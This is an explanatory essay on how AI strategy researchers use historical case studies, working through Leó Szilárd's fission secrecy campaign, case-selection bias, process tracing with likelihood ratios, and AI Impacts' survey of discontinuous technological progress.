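# Historical case studies in AI strategy research: what they contribute, where they mislead, and how they work with other methods

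## What is a historical case study, and why do AI strategists use it?

A historical case study closely examines one past episode to answer a broader question. Historians and political scientists have long written such studies, and since about 2012 people who work on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have too. They have studied the atomic bomb, genetic engineering, electricity, the 2008 financial crisis and other cases for evidence on how advanced AI might arrive and how governments and companies should prepare.

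AI strategists study history because advanced AI has no direct precedent. No society has lived through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Yet people will make decisions that shape AGI before it arrives. Carrick Flynn (2017), who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, listed some that were open at the time: whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, whether the law should impose strict liability for AI accidents, and whether intellectual-property rules for machine learning should be tighter or looser. Flynn mostly advised waiting, because legislators find it hard to reverse a law they have recently passed, an arms race is easier to start than to stop, and only three or four recommendations, such as funding safety research, seemed sound whatever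 happened. One reader replied that waiting also has drawbacks, since less careful people will write the policy in the meantime and keep the influence they gain by it. China had already published a national AI strategy some months earlier, which supported the reader's point. If governments will act anyway, indirect evidence is useful, and earlier technologies are an obvious source of it.

AI strategy research studies what governments, companies and others should do so that the arrival of advanced AI goes well. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) calls much the same field "AI governance" and distinguishes it from AI safety, the technical work on how to build the systems. Usage has never fully settled. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, LawAI's 2023 review of the vocabulary, begins by saying that debates in the field often lack clear terms. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an online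 overview, reserves "strategy" for research that sets high-level goals and calls the search for plans to reach them "tactics". Both kinds of research include historical work.

### Four ways of using the past

Talk of learning from history covers at least four different operations, and nuclear weapons can illustrate all of them.

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, released a 72-page **case study** by the researcher Katja Grace on Leó Szilárd, the physicist who foresaw nuclear weapons and tried to reduce the danger from them. People had cited Szilárd as an example of someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully acted on the prediction. To check this story, Grace went through primary and secondary sources and conducted two interviews. MIRI's summary, *New report*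 (2015), describes mixed findings. Szilárd correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He also patented the chain reaction in secret in 1934, but it is unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the army's attention, and it did neither. Unlike the short version of a story, a case study sets out the sequence of events in enough detail for a reader to check each link, including the links that failed. But Grace's conclusions are about one man, and MIRI warned that nobody had separately vetted them.

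Applying that report to AI requires an **analogy**, the inference that what held in a past case will hold in a present one because the two are alike in relevant ways. Dafoe's discussion of international bodies for AI has an example. The weakest body would only set safety standards, a task Dafoe takes from the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The strongest would itself control the dangerous materials, like the Atomic Development Authority that American planners proposed in the 1940s. Whether this model carries over to AI depends on whether AI has an input that, like uranium, is scarce, hard to hide and essential. A case study of the 1940s could establish what the planners proposed and why they failed, but not whether AI has such an input. Many analogies have no case study behind them, such as those likening AI to fire, climate change or a first meeting with aliens.

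A **base rate** is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to be counted together. To find one, a researcher has to ask how people in Szilárd's position usually fare, rather than what happened to Szilárd. In *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on the future of AI, tried to assemble such a set by following up 20 leads on efforts to head off a severe problem a decade or more in advance. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including the novelty of the threat, the complexity of the prediction that a solution required, and how little feedback people had while they worked on it. Szilárd's case, which the group had already studied and used for comparison, had a weighted average of 7.24. Alexander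 Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty scored 6.14, and the Moscow–Washington hotline scored 3.90 because it responded to a danger that everyone could already see.

These scores measure how well each case fits the class, not whether the effort worked. On its wiki, AI Impacts assessed fit first and left success and failure for later. The survey therefore produced candidates for a reference class but did not count how often such efforts succeed, so it can't support a claim that early action against a new danger "usually" succeeds or fails. Even the ranking is uncertain, because for more than half of the cases the upper end of Korzekwa's estimate was above Szilárd's score.

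A **long data series** leaves out the actors. For nuclear weapons, it might record the energy that a kilogram of explosive releases, from gunpowder onwards. It would show the size and date of the leap to the atomic bomb, but not the physicists or patents that would help explain it. The series that matter most in AI strategy concern computing. Dafoe cites two records of computing performance for a given cost, one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that begins in 1900 and one by the economist William Nordhaus that begins in 1940. Both show steady exponential growth. A series can also show a change of pace. AI Impacts found in 2017 that performance per dollar had recently been doubling every three to five years, compared with every 1.2 years over the preceding quarter-century. Dafoe argues that anyone forecasting from such a trend must have good reason to think it will continue and must know how the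 thing measured bears on the outcomes that matter. Cheaper computing, for example, matters to a strategist only because of what people can do with it.

The four are easy to confuse because a single sentence can rest on any of them. Suppose someone argues that governments will notice advanced AI late because they noticed the bomb late. Letters and minutes from 1939, when Szilárd and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, can show whether governments did notice the bomb late. Inferring that they will also notice AI late requires an analogy, with reasons to think that officials today are in a similar position with AI to the one officials then were in with fission. If the speaker means that governments generally notice late, the claim needs a count of technologies, including those that governments spotted early. A chart of public spending on nuclear research would show when attention rose, but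 not why. An objection that refutes one of these readings may not affect the others, which is why critics and defenders of historical comparison so often talk past each other.

### What researchers want to know

AI strategists mostly ask four kinds of questions about the past: how fast a technology moves, who gains from it, what anyone can control, and which institutions work. Dafoe's agenda includes all four.

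Dafoe points out that about ten years passed between Fleming's discovery of penicillin and a major funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, seeing a compelling demonstration and recognising the drug as worth serious investment. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. Dafoe uses these anecdotes to show that even people close to a transformative technology can fail to see it coming. They are enough to support that narrow point, but not a general claim about how often experts are surprised, because people rarely retell forecasts that turned out right.

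The question of who gains arises because AI appears to favour large companies. A firm with many customers collects more data, improves its product and attracts more customers, so a handful of companies might capture most of the value. In 2018, countries without such companies already feared that they would miss the most rewarding part of the business. Electrification, computerisation and industrialisation are the natural comparisons, because each involved a general-purpose technology, which spreads through most of the economy and keeps improving. Dafoe calls them "partial analogies" and leaves open what we can learn from them.

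Control was a current concern because researchers at that time published most basic AI work openly. Dafoe thought this could change if states came to see AI as a military or economic asset, and asked what could be learned from earlier attempts to restrict access to a technology. The physicist Szilárd made one such attempt, and for a while he persuaded colleagues to withhold sensitive results. Public opinion also limits how far a government can steer technology. American intelligence knew how advanced the Soviet space program was before Sputnik launched in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to play down the satellite's importance. Public alarm nonetheless redirected American technology policy within months and led to the creation of ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA.

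For institutions, Dafoe proposes studying failures and successes together. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed atomic energy under international authority, failed. Later arms-control efforts led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A study of either case alone could list the features of a success or a failure, but it could not show whether the case with the opposite outcome had the same features.

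### How the practice grew up

Governments commissioned this sort of work long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1965 the historian Bruce Mazlish edited a volume for NASA, *The Railroad and the Space Program*, whose contributors used the arrival of the railway in nineteenth-century America to consider the likely effects of spaceflight. NASA returned to the railway half a century later with Roger Launius's *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce* (2014), which examined six episodes in which the American government had helped private firms do something of public value. Launius drew a list of inducements from the transcontinental railroad, including land grants, government backing for company bonds, and contracts for services once the line could provide them. Antarctica offered a legal parallel to the Moon, because no nation can claim its land, and a practical one, because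 organisations outside the federal government supply the American stations there.

Launius wanted to help an industry grow and looked for forms of support that had already worked. AI strategists who turned to history mostly had the opposite concern, that the technology might advance faster than anyone could make it safe. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI under its earlier name, listed strategic research on AI risk, including a study of scientists who had given up dangerous research. If scientists have stopped voluntarily before, strategists can ask why they did and whether the same reasons might persuade people who build AI.

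A year later MIRI tried something broader. It asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled past events resembling the invention of AGI, and published the first results in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). Sinick and MIRI began with six features that a useful case would share with AGI:

- the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time;
- the world has very little experience of it;
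- a good outcome may require difficult global coordination;
- adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance;
- policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem;
- failure would be a global disaster and success a benefit to humanity.

Most of the candidates were a poor fit. Smallpox had been killing people for millennia before the campaign that eradicated it, so its timing surprised no one. Climate change was likely to harm mainly poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers had less reason to fear for themselves. Even on a high estimate, solar storms that damage power grids would cost about $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone some $13 trillion. The financial crisis fitted best because it hurt many powerful people, who nevertheless failed to foresee it or coordinate against it. Sinick judged it "a small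 but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal well with AI.

That verdict rested on a single book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI presented it as preliminary. A deeper difficulty is that MIRI excluded climate change and solar storms largely because their expected damage was small compared with AI's, but the expected damage from AI is itself disputed. A reader who puts it lower will find that more cases qualify. MIRI had produced a set of tests for analogies, with quick sketches of the cases. The Szilárd report, two years later, instead devoted all 72 of its pages to one episode.

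In 2015, the researcher Daniel Dewey divided work on the control of superintelligent machines into three areas: technical foresight (establishing what properties such machines might have), strategy (finding out how society could best reduce the risk of losing control of them), and system design (building machines that people could rely on or contain). Historical evidence is most clearly useful for strategy. It provides little information about the properties of a machine that does not exist, and even less about how to build one.

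Dafoe's 2018 research agenda widened the use of such evidence. It has three parts: the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the ideal arrangements that people would choose if they could cooperate well enough. Under politics, Dafoe treats the Baruch Plan and electrification as research topics, alongside formal models of arms races. Dafoe also asked how the nuclear arms race, industrialisation, electrification and computerisation each fail as analogies for AI. Policy institutes have since done similar work. In 2024 RAND, the American research organisation, opened a series called *What Is AI Like?* with a report by Vermeer on how governments had dealt with earlier technologies. Vermeer found no perfect analogue for AI among them, but argued that each holds lessons, because people may develop and use AI in several ways and a different precedent may suit each one.

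## How is a case study done, and how much can it prove?

By the late 1960s, case studies had lost much of their standing among political scientists. Researchers had written many, but each followed its author's interests and whatever records were easy to get, so nobody could combine the findings. *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison* (2005), by Alexander George and Andrew Bennett, describes a remedy that George had developed for studying deterrence and similar problems. The researcher asks the same general questions about every case, which makes the method "structured", and examines only the aspects relevant to the study's purpose, which makes it "focused". One aim was to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy when they face a new problem.

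### Stating the question

A researcher must first name the class of events the case belongs to. Levy, in *Case Studies*, suggests asking of any such work, "what is this a case of?" The Cuban missile crisis can be a case of deterrence, crisis management or negotiation, and each choice calls for different evidence. Szilárd's story could likewise be a case of forecasting, scientific secrecy or lobbying a government. In her report for MIRI, Grace treated it as an early effort to avert a predicted problem. She wanted to draw lessons for AI as well as check the familiar story.

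Archives can do much to settle whether the story is true, but whether it holds lessons depends on other cases and on AI itself. George and Bennett ask researchers to state what kind of study they are doing, because one that looks for new hypotheses can't also count as a test of them. A theory derived from one set of facts can be tested only against different or previously unexamined facts, though these may come from the same case. They use the term "plausibility probe" for a preliminary study of a little-tested idea, done to see whether a more laborious test is worthwhile. Grace's search for lessons in one man's career is closest to this kind of study.

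### Choosing the cases

George and Bennett warn against picking a case because it is interesting or well documented, and Szilárd's is both. His reputation for success was a good reason to check the story, but it makes his case a poor guide to how often such efforts succeed.

The same difficulty arose in 2013, when Jonah Sinick, posting as JonahS, introduced the project *Can we know what to do about AI?*. Carl Shulman, who had helped list examples of people acting on predictions ten or more years ahead, commented that many of them were known precisely because they had been prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures in the list was "almost meaningless". Sinick replied that this was too strong and that the project was not simply counting. Both agreed that systematic differences between the successes and the failures could still be informative.

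In a 2012 online post, *Why no love for this project?*, Luke Muehlhauser argued for more strategic research on AI and held up Norman Rasmussen's 1975 analysis of nuclear power plant safety as a model. He credited Rasmussen with correctly predicting several details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that earlier experts had missed. A commenter asked whether Muehlhauser had picked Rasmussen in hindsight, because his predictions had come true. If enough analysts list the ways a reactor might fail, one of the lists will probably resemble the next accident.

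Sinick later looked into the example, and JonahS's *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* supports the commenter's suspicion. Rasmussen's study ran to 21 volumes and made so many small predictions that a reader could pick out the correct ones afterwards. It did not cover reactors of the Three Mile Island type. Overall, it estimated one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but by Sinick's count the Three Mile Island accident came after about 500. Commenters thought the worldwide total was nearer 1,000 to 1,500. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one such accident would have been about 2.5% on Sinick's count and 5 to 7% on theirs, so either the world was unlucky or the estimate was too low. Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon had also used the example in a draft paper, but they dropped it before publication, partly because they had no time to check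 it.

Choosing cases because of how they ended is called selection on the outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome. Each time the conclusions changed. To see how this can happen, suppose a researcher wants to know whether early warnings help societies hold back dangerous technologies, and the full record consists of 20 technologies.

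| | Early warning | No early warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not held back | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

In this record, warnings did not predict whether societies would hold a technology back. Societies held back a quarter of the technologies that had a warning (4 of 16) and a quarter of those that had none (1 of 4). Someone who studies only the five technologies that societies held back will find warnings in four of them and may well conclude that warnings work, without seeing that warnings also preceded 12 of the other 15, the same 80%.

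The five cases still have some use. One society held back a technology without any early warning, which shows that a warning is not necessary, whatever happened in the other 15 cases. George and Bennett add that close study of cases with the same outcome can uncover different routes to it. They draw on David Collier and James Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), which argues that a set of cases with a single outcome is not biased in itself, and that researchers sometimes have good reason to narrow their range. Researchers go wrong when they use such a set to estimate how much a cause matters.

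### Putting the same questions to each case

The questions have to be general enough to fit every case in the class. For efforts like Szilárd's, a researcher might ask what the person predicted and on what evidence, what they did about it, how others responded, and how much would have happened anyway. In April 2014 Grace put similar questions to a historian of nuclear secrecy in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. She asked what Szilárd meant his patent to achieve, why other physicists disagreed with him, whether his actions were reasonable at the time, and whether the forethought was worth it. Most of these questions would apply equally well to Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance.

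Asking whether an effort "succeeded" is usually too crude. In their study of deterrence, George and Richard Smoke found that sorting cases into successes and failures hid several kinds of failure, each with its own explanation. Szilárd's efforts also need to be assessed separately, because the patent, the secrecy campaign and the approach to Roosevelt had different aims and different results.

Even the accuracy of his prediction depends on which parts of the patent one counts. Wellerstein told Grace that the 1934 patent assumed a nuclear process nobody had observed. Fission was still unknown, and Szilárd was imagining something closer to artificial radioactivity. He had no experimental support, and he planned to start his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein thought other physicists had reason to treat him as something of a crank, and that the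 patent looks visionary only to readers who ignore its mistakes. Popular accounts leave those mistakes out. But five years of thinking about chain reactions left Szilárd better prepared than anyone else when the news of fission came.

George and Bennett recommend building a chronology before trying to explain anything. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart pieced together one of the fullest chronologies of the secrecy campaign from letters, telegrams and interviews.

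In January 1939 Szilárd learned of fission and urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later cable to ask him not to publish. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. No cable had arrived by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons, the particles that would have to carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next.

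Szilárd then nearly succeeded. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's papers, leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that laboratories send papers to journals to establish priority but ask the journals to delay printing them. The French declined, and on 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

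In 1940 Szilárd tried again. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay one that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner did not realise it did. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks the physicists were censoring all American work on fission, with no government involvement.

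### Tracing causes

Process tracing tests a causal claim against the step-by-step record of a single case, whereas a chronology only shows the order of events. The researcher works out what evidence the supposed cause would have left, looks for it, and does the same for rival explanations. George and Bennett want the rivals to include explanations proposed by other scholars and by participants in the events. Otherwise, readers may suspect that the researcher has imposed a favourite theory.

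Traces differ in how much they prove. David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) distinguishes four tests. A claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, while failing weakens it only slightly. A straw-in-the-wind test slightly strengthens or weakens a claim. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, though Collier concedes that historians and social scientists can seldom eliminate a hypothesis for good.

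Likelihood ratios express these differences in numbers. A likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help to show whether the claim is true, as with the warnings in the table of 20 technologies. The figures below are invented to show the pattern that defines each test.

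| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 0.05 |

Under Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

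The letter that Szilárd and Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939 is often said to have started the American bomb programme. The letter led to an Advisory Committee on Uranium, so if the claim is true, the committee should have pressed for a bomb. The claim does badly on this hoop test. According to Wellerstein, the committee funded experiments on whether bombs or reactors were feasible. When British scientists reported in 1941 that the United States could probably build a bomb, the committee's chair did not pass the report on. A British emissary had to persuade other American scientists, including the administrator Vannevar Bush, who then took fission research away from the committee and sped it up.

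Suppose a reader begins 60% confident in the claim, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The reader judges that there was a 10% chance of finding such a passive committee if the letter drove the programme, and a 50% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. The new odds are 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, or a probability of 0.3 ÷ 1.3, which is about 23%. A reader who began 90% confident, with odds of 9, and judged the evidence the same way would end with odds of 1.8, or about 64%. The two readers still disagree, but they can see that this is because they began with different levels of confidence, not because they read the evidence differently.

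The percentages are judgements, and another historian might choose different ones. The names of the tests depend on the same judgements. James Mahoney (2012) points out that a hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw in the wind if there is serious doubt about it. Weart's causal claims vary in strength in much the same way. He writes that the French paper of April 1939 prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany, where physicists wrote to the authorities soon after it appeared. He says only that the paper may have played a part in the Soviet Union, where physicists sent letters about uranium at about the same time.

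Some evidence cannot distinguish between rival explanations. Weart presents Szilárd's patent as an attempt to control the use of his idea. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd wanted to interest the British authorities and get them to fund research, since security and technical staff would be sure to scrutinize a secret military patent. Szilárd asked for secrecy, and according to Wellerstein's history of the patent, the British office accepted it in 1936 and did not publish it until 1949. Szilárd also warned officials of the bombs that the invention might make possible. We would expect both the request for secrecy and the warning under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. George and Bennett advise keeping both explanations in such cases, and Grace did so.

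The American censorship of 1940 has two plausible causes, Szilárd's campaigning and the war. Szilárd had deliberately left scientists in Germany out of his scheme, yet they withheld their fission results once war broke out, so war alone could produce secrecy. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". But Weart traces Breit's concern about secrecy to long conversations with Szilárd and with Eugene Wigner, another of the campaigners, which is strong evidence that Szilárd contributed. Both causes can be real. In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier warns against assuming that rival explanations always exclude each other.

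### Asking what would have happened otherwise

An action made a difference if events would have gone differently without it. A statistician can check this by comparing cases with and without the action, but a researcher with only one case has to imagine the other. George and Bennett describe this as using a counterfactual to supply the missing control case. The imagined case is most credible when it changes one thing and uses known mechanisms to work out what would have followed.

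Wellerstein considered what would have happened without the letter to Roosevelt. He suspected that a committee like the one it led to would have formed elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into fission. He doubted that the letter affected when the bomb was ready, because the decisive push came from Britain. He called this speculative, and noted that the committee may have kept some scientists from taking up other war work.

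The French refusal is harder to trace to a single cause. Joliot's team disliked secrecy on principle, feared losing priority and funding, expected the results to leak, and thought a bomb was many years off. A news agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the same discovery. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them, because as far as the team knew, only two refugees were behind it. That is possible, but the team had so many other reasons to refuse that it might have done so anyway.

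The best argument for Szilárd's influence concerns carbon. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but eventually kept it secret when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That would have required the Germans to believe the American figure over their own and then overcome every other obstacle to a bomb.

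MIRI therefore summarises Grace's conclusions cautiously, saying that Szilárd's efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference to what did happen, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reads Grace as finding limited or ambiguous success at best, while crediting the campaign with helping to bring about later censorship and making physicists more aware of how others might use their work. A firmer verdict would require knowing how fast the German project would have moved without Szilárd, which archives cannot show.

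### Adding a second case

One case can disprove a claim that something always happens or never does. It can also count heavily against a theory that fails in what George and Bennett call a "most-likely" case, one where the theory ought to work best. It is unclear whether Szilárd's case qualifies. He saw the danger years early and knew many of the leading physicists in a small field, so if early action ever works, it should have worked for him. But in 1939 he had no job or settled home, and Fermi's opposition weakened his efforts from the start, so someone who stresses those handicaps will be impressed that he achieved anything.

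A second case helps most when the causes of its outcome are separate from those of the first. For example, a reader might give a 30% chance to the general claim that dangerous results usually stay unpublished when worried scientists appeal to their colleagues. The reader then studies American fission research in 1940, where such appeals did end in secrecy. If the reader thinks secrecy was 80% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the probability of the claim rises from 30% to 63%. An unrelated case from another science and another decade, with the same outcome and likelihoods, would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise the probability to 87%.

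Suppose the second case is British fission research in the same war. If the war rather than the appeals produced secrecy in America, it very probably did so in Britain too. Given the American result, British secrecy is therefore likely whether the claim is true (say 95%) or false (say 80%). The ratio of these two likelihoods is only about 1.2, so the probability that the claim is true rises from 63% to just 67%. Ten studies of wartime physicists could add less evidence than one study of chemists or biologists in peacetime.

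### Stating when the lesson carries over

Toby Ord (2022), who studied the making of the atomic bomb for insights about AI, cautions that the development of such a technology depends partly on chance and might go differently a second time. He compares its history to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which can alert the reader to dangers and strategies but is not a map. Using this history well means stating how the bomb's development differs from AI's. For the same reason, George and Bennett want researchers to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and they prefer a narrow generalisation that holds under those conditions to a broad one that holds only loosely.

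A study of early nuclear governance by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, lists similarities between nuclear technology and AI, including international competition, complex and fast-moving science, and fear among elites of an existential risk. It then gives a longer list of differences. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled and funded early nuclear technology. AI research is also more public and more international, and costs less to enter.

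Those differences matter for Szilárd's secrecy campaign. Few laboratories in 1939 could have done the French team's experiment, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Most of the people Szilárd approached feared the same enemy. Even so, one unwilling laboratory defeated the first attempt, and the second succeeded only as France was falling. The lesson that scientists can agree among themselves to withhold results therefore applies where few groups can produce the dangerous result, a few people control its publication, and nearly everyone involved already sees the danger.

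## Does history suggest that AI will advance in sudden jumps?

Szilárd's campaign is one episode, so it gives little evidence of how often technologies leap ahead of expectations. Estimating that requires counting such leaps, which AI Impacts began doing in 2015, partly because researchers disagreed about whether AI would reach human-level ability through steady improvement or in a sudden leap. The group argued that a leap would be more likely to surprise people, arrive sooner than predicted and shift power abruptly. If a leap is likely, researchers should put more effort into preparation and early warning, and less into working out when present trends will reach human level.

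### Measuring a jump in years

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. The group asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on its website, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then looked for historical data on measures that these technologies might have affected. When it wrote up the method, it had examined about fifty of the suggestions only partly or not at all.

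AI Impacts calls a leap in progress a discontinuity and measures its size by how many years earlier the progress arrived than it would have at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large".

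The answer depends on how the researcher estimates the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and it generally did not look for better-fitting curves.

The atomic bomb was a huge leap in explosive power whether the earlier trend is treated as exponential or linear, but the choice of trend greatly changes the measured size of the leap. In round figures, the best explosive went from 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT, weight for weight, in about a thousand years. The atomic bomb of 1945 reached about 4,500 times. On an exponential trend, the earlier progress amounts to two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at that rate. On a linear trend, power rose by 1.5 times that of TNT every thousand years, so the same increase would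 have taken about 3 million years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and values, and puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend.

Whether the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, was a large jump depends on the curve used to measure it. The ship was about six times larger by volume than any other afloat. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. *Historic trends in ship size* puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. But the growth of warships had been speeding up, roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that climbs to infinity at a fixed date, in this case about 1869. Against a hyperbola, the jump is only 11 or 13 years, depending on the measure,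 but it could hardly have been bigger because the curve was only about 11 years from infinity.

The hyperbola fits the years before 1858 well, but it would have been a terrible forecast, because it predicted ships of unlimited size in 1869. Nuño Sempere, who studied ship lengths separately in *Discontinuous Progress*, noted that other ships took 41 years to overtake the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years before its owners sold it. A researcher who accepts any curve that fits the past can explain away many jumps, while one who insists on simple curves will count some ordinary acceleration as a jump.

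AI Impacts tried to deal with part of this problem by having a researcher judge whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. A jump was not robust if the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to show a trend. The jump in light intensity from argon flashes, a very bright light source from 1943, was measured as about 1,000 years of progress, but Katja Grace did not count it as robust. Only 14 of the 39 large jumps passed, so this judgement greatly affects the results.

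### Ten leaps of more than a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Ten events each produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
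| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
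| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a jump in any given year, but jumps made up 14% of its total progress because they were so large. The 0.1% is the natural starting point for estimating whether AI will jump next year, and the 14% for estimating whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, during a jump. The annual figure depends heavily on how the trends are combined. It averages the rates of separate trends, and when AI Impacts pooled all the years of all the trends, the rate was about 0.02%, largely because some series begin with thousands of years of poor data.

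Famous inventions did not always produce jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that penicillin caused no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too poor to be sure.

The number of jumps depended heavily on the kind of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product that was not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for ways to improve the measures they care about most, and find many small improvements.

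Nuclear weapons give some support to the idea that AI will advance in sudden jumps. The first atomic bombs brought a huge jump in explosive power by weight, but no clear jump in power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to manufacture, or $111,000 including the cost of developing the weapon. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online post, compares the cost per death with that of firebombing and estimates that atomic weapons cost about the same during the Second World War but about a tenth as much by 1950.

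Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people should expect fast progress to continue after a jump.

### Jumps that people could have seen coming

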